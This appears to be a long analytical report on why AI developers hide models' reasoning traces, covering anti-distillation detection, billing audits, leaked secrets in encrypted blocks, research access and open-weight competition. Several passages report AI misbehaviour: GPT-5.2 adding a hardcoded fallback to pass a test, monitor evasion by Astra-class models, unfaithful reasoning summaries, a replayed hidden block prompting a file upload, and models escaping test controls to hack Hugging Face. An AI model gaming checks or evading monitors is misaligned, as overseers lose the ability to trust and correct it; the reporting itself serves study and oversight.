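A single alarm is a poor reason to ban an account, because many blocked requests are honest when extraction is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifiers catch 99% of attempts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A billion requests would then produce 990,000 correct alarms and 999,000 false ones, so about half of the blocked requests would be honest. If only one request in 10,000 were an attempt, 91% of the blocked requests would be honest.

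False alarms also add up over long tasks. If they occurred at random, a programmer's agent that sends 300 requests would have a 26% chance of triggering at least one. But they probably fall mostly on customers whose honest work resembles extraction, such as teachers who ask for every step.

A 99% cut could force a distiller to send 100 times as many requests. If each request used to yield one trace, collecting 10,000 traces would now take a million requests. At 12,000 tokens each, 10,000 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $3,000, so the bill would rise to about $300,000 if failed requests cost as much as successful ones. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, but those it stops early may cost less because they may contain little text. A large firm could afford this, but it would have more trouble sending a million similar requests unnoticed. Screening each request therefore also makes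 the campaign behind them easier to find.

This calculation assumes that the cut came from a lower success rate per request. If it came from account bans, or from distillers giving up or moving to another developer, the remaining distillers may need far fewer than 100 times as many requests.

### Why many requests are easier to judge than one

A distiller and an honest customer can send exactly the same request, so Javaheri and colleagues recommend batch-level defences, which judge a set of related requests together.

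*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) takes this approach. It looks at a window of traffic, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole API. It treats the requests in the window as draws from a mixture

$$(1-\rho)\,P_b + \rho\,P_a$$

where $P_b$ is the distribution of ordinary requests, $P_a$ that of the attacker's, and $\rho$ the attacker's share of the traffic. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives requests with similar meanings similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a reference set of ordinary requests and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The developer sets the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary windows it is willing to flag.

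A simplified version that counts a single feature shows why this helps. Suppose 20% of a distiller's requests ask for complete reasoning in a fixed format, and 1% of ordinary requests do. If one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, a request with this feature still has only a 0.2% chance of being a distiller's. In a window of $N$ requests, however, the number with the feature will exceed the usual number by about

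$$z = \rho\,(0.20-0.01)\sqrt{\frac{N}{0.01\times 0.99}}$$

standard deviations, the usual measure of chance variation. If the window holds 1,000 requests and a tenth of them are the distiller's, about 29 will have the feature instead of 10. Then $z$ is 6, which chance would almost never produce.

Now suppose the same traffic comes from 100 accounts with ten requests each. For each account $z$ is 0.6, and none of them stands out. The developer could test the whole API's traffic instead, but if the distiller sends only one in 1,000 of its requests, $z$ returns to 6 only after about 10 million requests. The developer still wouldn't know which accounts to ban. Ordinary traffic also changes from week to week, for example when a school term starts, and that change could easily exceed the distiller's effect.

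AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the signs of a distillation campaign as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive requests and content that matches what is needed to train a model. An insurer that runs one instruction over 50,000 claim letters also shows the first two signs, so the model's developer has to look at the content to tell the insurer from a distiller.

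Defences that examine many requests together can also detect an attacker's search for a request that works. Javaheri and colleagues cite Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that sends a model many requests to find one that gets past its safeguards. The long series of failed requests looks suspicious even if the final one looks harmless.

Screening and bans can be too slow, though. Javaheri and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the only real-time defences they knew of judged one response at a time, and that developers probably recognised campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running, but MiniMax had already collected many answers, which a ban doesn't take back. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, a week's delay would have let through about 20 million exchanges.

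### Resold accounts

The reported distillers spread their requests over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each, and a programmer's agent can make that many in a few long tasks. Resellers make the pattern harder to see. They buy access through many accounts and pass on requests from their own customers, so one account may mix a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers, who would also be cut off if the account were banned.

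OpenAI looks for such networks by checking for links between accounts and between their requests. It then bans the whole group, because banning accounts one at a time would leave the rest running. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, far more than before the summer. This figure doesn't measure how much distillation OpenAI prevents, since a network can open new accounts. OpenAI also shares what it learns with other developers, which helps them when a banned distiller tries their models next.

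Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policies have required companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. Firms that only build a model into a feature of their own app are exempt. OpenAI can now close an unapproved reseller's account without proving that any of its customers was distilling. But a reseller that already uses false names is unlikely to apply. Account bans also don't stop a firm that buys existing transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the firm never sends a request.

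*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method meant to make extra accounts less useful to a distiller without identifying them. A model generates its words partly at random, so 50 accounts that ask the same question would normally get a variety of solutions. The method links these random choices across accounts, using the meaning of the question and the number of times each account has asked it. In the simplest case, all 50 accounts get the same first answer, so the distiller gets one example instead of 50. Each account on its own still gets answers with the model's normal probabilities, so honest customers get the same quality. Adding accounts then improves the distiller's student model less than it otherwise would. A distiller with enough different questions to ask each one only once would probably lose much less.

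### Grading and task writing

A rival does not need the hidden reasoning if it uses the teacher only to grade its own model's attempts or to write new tasks, because the grade or task is the visible answer. Classifiers that look for leaked reasoning would not stop this, and Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning tokens would not include it. Javaheri and colleagues do not count grading as distillation, but they expect many-request defences to help against it.

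A single grading request is little evidence of distillation, because schools also mark essays with a rubric and software firms score their own chatbots' replies. OpenAI's new policy therefore forbids customers to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data only if the purpose is to build a model that would replace OpenAI's own. The ban also applies to customers who do this work for someone else or who train no model themselves. OpenAI has clear grounds to close an account once it knows the purpose, but it can rarely tell the purpose from the requests.

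A developer can judge single requests more reliably if it restricts a subject instead of a purpose. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy its cyber skills, and the developer did not need to know why Zhipu was asking. Javaheri and colleagues consider restricting a subject a sensible trade-off when the subject is dangerous. Restricting mathematics or ordinary programming would not be sensible, because customers pay for help with them.

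Even a successful ban may only make distillers switch to another company's model. According to Interconnects, most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data, which uses many tokens to produce a few good training examples. Many companies' models can do that, although one is usually best.

### Attempts, tokens and the student

OpenAI's percentages measure success per attempt, and Anthropic's measure how many reasoning tokens distillers obtained. Neither measures how good a student model the distillers could still train, so these figures don't show whether the defences prevented copying.

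A distiller with a low success rate can still collect enough data by making more attempts, and it may not need much. Alibaba's campaign involved 151 million exchanges. If 99% of them had yielded nothing, the remaining 1.5 million would still have been almost twice the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its six distilled R1 models.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A firm with more chips can therefore use reinforcement learning to make up for some of the reasoning traces it fails to obtain. It can also collect summaries and answers, which no classifier blocks because customers are supposed to read them.

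The training experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to the right measure, but they compared a student trained on all the full traces with one trained only on summaries. They therefore cover only the cases where the safeguards fail completely or work perfectly. After a cut of 90 to 99%, a distiller has the summaries and some of the full traces, and its student could perform anywhere between those two.

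A developer could test whether the few traces that still leak past new safeguards help a distiller. It would give a team of attackers a fixed budget and number of accounts, the kind of limits Libon and colleagues want stated, and have the team attack the old safeguards and then the new ones. The developer would train a separate student on everything the team obtained in each round, continue with reinforcement learning, and test both students. For comparison, it would also need a third student trained only on summaries and answers. If the student from the new safeguards did no better than the third, the leaked traces would not have helped.

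## What hidden reasoning costs customers and outside researchers

Developers hide reasoning from all their customers because they can't reliably tell distillers from everyone else. Most people who lose access don't plan to copy a model. Some are programmers who want to know why their software failed, and others are researchers who study how models behave.

### Finding faults in long tasks

Suppose a firm has an agent clean up its customer database overnight, and 4,000 records are missing the next morning. The firm's own software ran the agent's commands, so its log includes the one that deleted the records. But the log doesn't show why the model gave that command. The model may have mistaken real customers for test data 40 steps earlier. The reasoning trace would probably show this, and the firm could then label its test data more clearly. Without the trace, the firm has to guess the cause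 and run the task again to test the guess.

O’Shei objects to hidden reasoning because, he argues, the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Customers who can't read it may notice the problem only after the agent has done something destructive. With live access, they could have another program watch the trace and stop the agent in time. O’Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, and he gives no figures on how often customers catch faults this way.

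Developers offer the reasoning summary instead, and a customer can ask the model to explain itself. OpenAI trains its models to keep giving ordinary explanations while refusing to copy out their reasoning. But an explanation written afterwards may give a plausible reason instead of the real one. The firm could make the agent state its reason before every risky command and wait for approval. That would have prevented the deletion only if the stated reason revealed the mistake, and somebody would have had to stay up to read it.

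### Edited conversations

Programs that run long tasks often edit earlier parts of a conversation. They replace old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long, shorten tool outputs, insert reminders or change the list of tools. On their newest models, Anthropic and OpenAI tie each block of reasoning to the conversation before it, so an edit like this invalidates every later block.

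Suppose an agent has made 100 requests, each of which produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and its program then shortens a test result from the tenth request. About 90 blocks of reasoning become useless. Regenerating all that reasoning would cost the customer $4.50 for 90,000 tokens, at $50 per million. The real cost is probably lower, because the model may need only part of its old reasoning and the customer no longer pays to send the old blocks. But a program that shortens something every few requests will incur the cost repeatedly.

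OpenAI warns in its documentation of higher costs, longer waits and sometimes worse answers, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic says that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens, and advises customers to do it only until they update their software. Neither company is reported to have measured the typical increase.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tools that avoid the problem. Anthropic has two features in beta. One summarises older messages but keeps the latest ones word for word, and can prepare the summary in the background while the agent works. The other lets a program add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. OpenAI's tool for shortening conversations also preserves the reasoning that follows, and the company recommends adding new messages at the end instead of rewriting old ones.

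Customers who adapt may even save money, because the server can reuse its earlier processing of a conversation if the text hasn't changed. This also makes the next response faster. Firms that built their own software for managing conversations do most of the work of adapting. People who use Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything, although switching accounts mid-session makes the next response slower and uses more tokens.

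### Charges for blocked requests

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on 24 September 2026. Anthropic charges only when the safeguard that blocked the request has a false positive rate below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, and Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. An honest customer whose request one of these safeguards blocks by mistake therefore pays without getting an answer.

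The average loss is small. If Anthropic wrongly blocked 0.1% of a firm's requests, and those requests cost as much as the others, a firm that spends $100,000 a month would lose about $100 a month. But customers whose honest work resembles extraction would probably lose more. For example, Anthropic's classifiers block requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning, so a language school that asks for explanations in two languages might trigger them often. The school could also run into the tighter limits, which would hurt it more than the lost fees.

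Anthropic acknowledges these drawbacks. It also says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. A trillion output tokens cost $25 million at $25 per million, though many of the distillers' tokens may have been cheaper input tokens. Given this lost revenue, Anthropic is unlikely to be blocking requests to collect the fees. But customers who paid for blocked requests still got nothing for their money. A refund after a successful appeal would help them and would hardly weaken the deterrent, since distillers would rarely win.

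### Paying for unseen tokens

Customers also pay for hidden reasoning when everything works. Anthropic and OpenAI both bill reasoning as output, even when the customer receives no reasoning text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of an OpenAI request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would cost about 6.6 cents at $25 per million tokens. The customer sees the token count on the bill but has no text to check it against.

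*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it token inflation when a provider raises the number of hidden tokens to charge more, without necessarily improving the answer. The simplest way is to report more tokens than the model wrote. A provider could also have the model write useless text, so the customer would overpay even though the count was correct. Anthropic's customers can cap the charge, because reasoning counts towards the maximum length they set for a response. But if they set the maximum too low, the model may run out of tokens before it finishes the answer.

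Researchers have proposed two ways to audit these bills without revealing the trace. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider gives a trusted auditor a commitment, a fingerprint of the hidden text that the provider can't later match to a different text. The provider also sends embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the tokens. The auditor uses the commitment to check the token count and the embeddings to check that the reasoning is relevant to the answer, which should expose padding.

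Random checks can be powerful if the auditor can recognise a fake. Suppose a provider has invented a share $f$ of the reasoning passages, and the auditor checks $k$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one fake is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With a tenth of the passages invented and 20 checks, the chance is 88%.

The other method, called PALACE, needs no commitment from the provider. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* trains a model to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and the customer compares the estimate with the bill. The check can only be rough, because a model may reason for very different lengths on two similar questions, but it could still reveal a provider that routinely doubled its token counts.

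*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a dishonest provider could defeat both methods. Against *CoIn*, the provider reuses old reasoning or invents plausible passages, which the auditor can't recognise as fake even with more checks. This attack raised the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection. At that rate, the bill for 2,624 tokens would grow from 6.6 cents to about $1.03. Against PALACE, the provider can rewrite its answers, add trigger words or supply misleading training data, so that PALACE's estimate rises along with the bill. The paper concludes that greater transparency can't guarantee an accurate count as long as the provider controls the evidence.

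The best evidence that developers count tokens honestly comes from an attack in which Panfilov and colleagues got weaker models to copy out hidden traces. The typical copy had as many tokens as the developer had billed for the trace. If a developer had been charging for twice as many tokens as the model wrote, the copies should have been about half as long. This wasn't a proper audit, because the researchers assumed that the bills were correct and used them to check the copies, which they measured with the developers' own token counters. They also couldn't tell whether the models had reasoned for longer than necessary. Still, the match is hard to explain if any of the three developers was inflating its counts on these problems. The developers then repaired the flaw that allowed the attack, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison.

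A future audit could use confidential computing's attestation features. An approved program in the protected part of the server would count the tokens and sign the total, so the customer would have to trust the chip maker and the program instead of the developer's billing department. This would show whether the model wrote the billed tokens, but not whether the answer required them.

### Secrets in encrypted blocks

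A model that works with a firm's files may repeat a password or a client's address in its reasoning. The encrypted block of reasoning then contains that information, and the customer who stores the block can't see the information or delete it from the block. Removing names and passwords from the readable part of a conversation doesn't remove them from the encrypted part.

Trying to remove secrets from a conversation can copy them into the hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found that when users asked an agent to anonymise a session, the model often reread the history and listed in its reasoning the sensitive values it had to remove. In one published session, a coding model listed the API keys that had to be removed from a project before its owner put it online. The reasoning block still held those keys afterwards, even if the visible files were clean.

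The researchers collected 6,708 sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded the 315,320 blocks in them, an average of 47 per session. A language model flagged possible secrets, and a second check separated real ones from placeholders such as "password123". They found sensitive items in only 0.3% of the blocks but 4.9% of the sessions.

Panfilov and colleagues' main count is 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. They also give a larger number in a post for Snyk, a security firm that took part in the work.

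| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 549 | Personal data and credentials, given as the result of the whole scan |
| 704 | Items from real users' sessions only |
| 912 | Items from real users' sessions and from tests of AI agents |

The first total covers the whole scan but is smaller than the second, which covers only part of it, so the first can't be a complete count under the same definition. Neither the paper's main text nor the post explains the difference. Both report 62 API keys and 33 passwords from real users' sessions. The labelling rules probably raise all the totals somewhat, since the second check counted doubtful items as real and ignored claims that a key no longer worked.

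Encryption hid only 64 of the 704 items from their owners. The other 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where the owners could have found them by reading their own logs, so most of these leaks came from publishing a transcript without checking it. Some of the 64 may have come from the model's stored memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained in the encrypted block after the user deleted them from the visible text. Companies' private logs probably hold many more secrets than sessions that people chose to publish.

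Hidden text could also contain instructions. In one case, a replayed block of hidden text made a model write a script that uploaded the user's file to a stranger's server.

The developers' repairs stopped outsiders from decoding blocks, and Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for tying its newest models' blocks to an account. But customers still can't inspect their own blocks. The Snyk post advises them to remove all reasoning blocks before sharing a transcript, and to assume that any secret in a block they have already shared has been stolen. Removing the blocks is safe, but whoever continues the session won't have the earlier reasoning.

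Keeping reasoning on the developer's server would protect privacy better, because a customer who published a log would reveal only reference numbers. The developer could also delete the reasoning at the customer's request, but customers still couldn't read it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers should at least tell customers when a model's hidden reasoning includes personal information.

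### What a trace can reveal about intentions

A model's actions are often ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and the command is the same in both cases. The reasoning trace may reveal which, because on a hard task the model has to write down intermediate steps to use them later, so a plan with several steps will usually leave some sign in the text. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considers the trace a potentially richer signal for monitoring than actions and answers alone.

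Panfilov and colleagues found an example among the published sessions, in which a user asked GPT-5.2 for a program that factors 15 by simulating a quantum computer. The model considered cheating by returning 3 and 5 whatever the simulation produced, but noted that hidden tests with other numbers might expose this. It settled on a program that tried to use the simulation's results and returned 3 and 5 if that failed. A programmer who saw only the code might take the fallback for sensible caution, but the trace shows that the model added it to pass the check even if its method didn't work.

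The researchers believe theirs is the first fully independent report of such behaviour outside tests. They could write it only because of the flaw in the encryption. They searched for the word "cheat", a crude method that misses models that use other words. Many GPT traces consisted of clipped, repetitive phrases, and some models reasoned partly in Chinese, Russian or Japanese. The researchers think reliable detection would need a monitor trained on a model's own way of reasoning. Outsiders can't train one without the traces.

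### Why a summary may mislead

Researchers can still read the summaries, but these can leave out important parts of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a competition problem about a pentagon. The model began its reasoning trace by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before any calculation. The summary instead described solving the problem as a student would, with the law of cosines, two right triangles and a plan to set up coordinates.

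Some of the calculations in the summary do appear later in the trace, but the summary left out that the model had started from the answer. A researcher who wanted to know whether Claude can solve such problems or only remembers them would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The omission is understandable, because a summary has to drop most of the text and a passing remark about a familiar problem looks less important than the geometry.

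Panfilov and colleagues report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they didn't measure how common such summaries are. A clear summary can also hide that the reasoning was barely legible. The full trace is imperfect evidence too, because a model may reach its answer in a way it doesn't write down, but it is still more direct evidence of what the model did than a second model's summary of it.

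### What developers can check themselves

Developers reply that they still read the traces, so hiding them from customers doesn't end monitoring. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that preserving its ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of its research. But it also found in testing that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when told to. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, and reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

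OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders also have to trust the reassuring parts. They can't examine the traces to check whether the monitors missed other behaviour, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

Developers also argue that hiding the trace removes the pressure to make it look good. One test by Panfilov and colleagues supports this argument. When they asked Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, its trace covered the cars' weaknesses, but its answer contained only advice for manufacturers. If customers could read the trace, Anthropic would have to filter it or train the model not to reason about such things, and that training could make the trace less useful to Anthropic's own monitors.

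This is a good argument against showing every trace to every customer, but a much weaker one against showing traces to researchers who have agreed to keep them confidential. If a few researchers read about car theft in a trace, the developer will feel little pressure to tidy the trace up, especially if the researchers know why the car theft is there.

### Controlled access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give some outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

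In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor's scope therefore determines whether it can read full traces. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to read them if ordinary Anthropic employees can.

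These evaluators could answer some of the open questions quickly, for example by comparing traces with the summaries that customers received. But the companies choose who gets access, and a handful of people can study only a few questions at a time. Other scientists also can't check the work for mistakes by repeating it, as they normally would.

Developers could also give vetted university researchers a limited number of traces. A random sample of 1,000 would show how often summaries are misleading, to within about three percentage points. If a researcher leaked the sample, a distiller would gain little, since DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 examples.

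Rare behaviour is harder to study this way. If a model planned to deceive its user in one session out of 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many traces would be valuable to a distiller, since Zhang and colleagues improved a student model with reconstructed traces for only 10,000 questions. The developer could instead run the researchers' search program on its own servers and release only the counts and a few matching passages. The researchers would then have to trust that the developer had searched all the sessions it claimed to.

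Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that anyone could study it for problems. Competitors would gain less from an old model's reasoning than from the newest model's, but an older model can still be a good teacher for a weaker student. Researchers would also learn less about the models now in use, which may reason differently and be better at hiding it.

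## Competition, open models and government policy

Hiding a model's reasoning harms customers and outside researchers, so it is justified only if its benefits outweigh that harm. The argument for hiding it depends on three claims: hiding reasoning slows rivals down, slower rivals make the world safer or let developers earn back their investment, and this gain exceeds the harm to competition and open development. The second and third claims matter only if the first is true.

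### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the firms that American developers accuse of distillation publish their weights, so the lag between open-weight and closed models roughly measures how well these firms keep up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored both kinds of model on one index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

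Any figure for the lag means little without its date, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Other estimates come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and others at the research group Epoch AI, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

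| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

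The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests understate how far behind open-weight models are, perhaps because some of the public questions end up in the models' training data. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which used a different index, found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months.

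### Why the lag cannot isolate the effect of hiding

By Raschka's count, the open-weight model R1 was 130 days behind when it came out on 20 January 2025. That count starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first model to hide its reasoning. R1 therefore caught up with it in a little over four months. K3.1 Pro took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1, the first Claude model to bind its reasoning blocks to their conversations. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release.

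These figures don't show how long the lag would have been without the defences, so they don't prove that the defences are useless. Moonshot could also have trained K3.1 Pro on reasoning it collected before September. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. If the new defences work, their effect may appear only in models trained on data Moonshot collected later.

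Chinese commentators disagreed about what a lull in Chinese flagship releases showed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a period from late July to late October when Chinese developers released only small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out new flagships. Some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. 佘 calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample, since Moonshot released it after the defences had tightened. The timing is weak evidence for either view, because Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and a quiet two or three months after K3 was normal.

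Chips also affect the lag. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That imbalance would probably leave Chinese models behind even if every developer published its reasoning traces. But some Chinese firms may have more computing power than the official rules allow. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If both accusations are true, outsiders can't tell how much of K3's capability comes from the chips and how much from Fable.

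In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that both the chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation could slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, an estimate that covers only the effect of the chip curbs.

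Comparing Moonshot with Amazon doesn't show how much distillation helps either. The American agencies don't accuse Amazon of distilling other firms' models, and Amazon's open model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Distillation might explain that gap, but Amazon may also have put less effort into its model.

The longer lag in cybersecurity is perhaps better evidence that defences can delay copying. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in Barry's comparison, and Zhipu had given up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. However, those safeguards restrict what Fable will do; they don't hide its reasoning. Moonshot also says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), which could lengthen the lag for reasons unrelated to copying.

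Researchers could learn more by measuring the lag separately for different skills, because hiding reasoning should matter more on long tasks than on short problems. If the lag for several of the accused firms grew on long tasks after September 2026 but not on short problems, that would suggest the defences were the cause. A chip shortage could also widen the lag most on long tasks, so researchers would need to compare firms with different access to chips. A pattern would probably take at least a year of new releases to appear.

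### What a delay would be worth

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. For AISI, the lag between closed and open models therefore gives advance notice of when closed models' abilities will be available without safeguards.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows why such notice could matter. Makers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Lee gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and it used them to work out attacks that needed a single click from the victim. It succeeded against six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. If models with this ability had become freely available a few months later, browser makers would have had time to speed up their delivery of fixes, though the delay would have been of little value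 unless they used it that way.

A constant lag also doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading. In December AISI found that K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skills Moonshot had tried to limit, performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. The lag had broadly held, but the models anyone could download had become considerably more capable.

In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) makes another version of the safety argument, which is that a law against distillation would give American developers a longer lead and therefore time to be careful. But her first example of danger is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around their controls during a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Slowing Chinese firms would not have prevented that. A longer lead would help with such risks only if American developers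 spent the extra time on safety, and 佘 notes that they called for slowing frontier AI while releasing one flagship model after another.

The financial argument needs fewer assumptions. The longer rivals take to match a model, the longer its developer can charge a higher price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A delay would therefore protect some of Anthropic's revenue, though customers would pay higher prices for longer. Society accepts a similar trade-off with patents, which keep prices higher for a time to encourage invention. But unlike a developer that hides its model's reasoning, a patent holder has to publish how the invention works in return.

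### Refusing distillers' money

Distillers pay for the tokens they use, and Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing them. Four trillion output tokens at Opus 4.8's price, for example, would have brought in $100 million. A leading model costs more than that to train, so Anthropic still has a reason to refuse distillers.

Other companies don't have the same incentive. According to 许, Anthropic said that companies in the industry often have an incentive to allow distillation, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Suppose serving a distiller brings in $10 million of profit but later costs American developers $100 million in lost sales. A developer that bears 40% of those losses would end up $30 million worse off, so it refuses. A company that only resells access to other developers' models would gain $10 million, because it bears none of the losses.

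Cloud companies have mixed incentives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to American frontier models and to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, as CNAS points out, so they can profit whichever models customers choose. Google also develops its own frontier model, which gives it a stronger reason to stop others from copying.

### Why one weak provider matters

A distiller chooses the provider with the weakest defences. Suppose four companies sell access to equally good teacher models, and three of them cut the amount of reasoning that distillers can extract by 99%. A distiller can still collect as much as before by sending every request to the fourth company, even though the average cut across the four is about 74%. This is why Anthropic urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences when it described its own.

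Some teacher models are better than others, so a provider with weak defenses does more damage if it sells a strong model. It can even undo the defenses of the developer whose model it sells. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises that customers' requests and answers are "not shared with any model providers". CNAS notes that this promise may keep a developer from noticing a distillation campaign against its own model. A distiller can also split its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each sees only part of the campaign.

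Resellers also stand between developers and users. Some, such as OpenRouter, are legitimate services that direct each request to a suitable model, but the model's developer sees only the reseller's account. Others sell unauthorised access to customers in China. One of these, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts and includes the loss in its prices.

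Copied skills can also spread without further access to American models. If a firm trains an open-weight model on reasoning it extracted from Claude, other firms can download that model and train their own models on its outputs. Anthropic could then ban all of these firms from using Claude, but their models would keep the skills.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini

Competition from open models has already led OpenAI to show users more reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and its chatbot displayed the full reasoning trace. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of that month, and in early February it began showing users a more detailed account of the model's reasoning. OpenAI still rewrote the reasoning before showing it and kept the original trace hidden.

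The timing suggests that R1's popularity influenced OpenAI, whose reasons for hiding traces hadn't changed. As a compromise, OpenAI showed more detailed summaries, which gave users more of what they liked about R1 without giving distillers the full text. The summaries still helped distillers somewhat, because the added detail makes the trace easier to reconstruct.

Customers who want to read the reasoning can still choose an open-weight model. When Willison tried K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API, he received the reasoning trace along with the answer. If hiding reasoning slows open-weight developers, it also weakens the competition that encouraged OpenAI to show more reasoning.

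### What open models give other developers

The developer of an open-weight model can hide the model's reasoning in its own chatbot, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine and read the full reasoning trace. Many licences, including DeepSeek's for R1, also allow users to train other models on these traces.

Open models have been useful to researchers. Zhang and colleagues used R1's public traces to test how well a distiller could reconstruct hidden ones, and Kopiczko and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model as a teacher for agents. Without such models, outsiders could hardly have tested whether hiding reasoning works. Distillation also helps organisations that build open models with far less money than the frontier developers. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, used it to develop Olmo 3. AISI adds that open weights let people run a model privately,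 adapt it to particular tasks and do safety research that closed models don't allow.

Small developers can also find out which models they may distill. According to CNAS, OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation. The setting is voluntary, so it helps honest firms follow the rules but does not stop others. Some frontier developers also offer authorized ways to distill their models. OpenAI, for instance, sells business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions.

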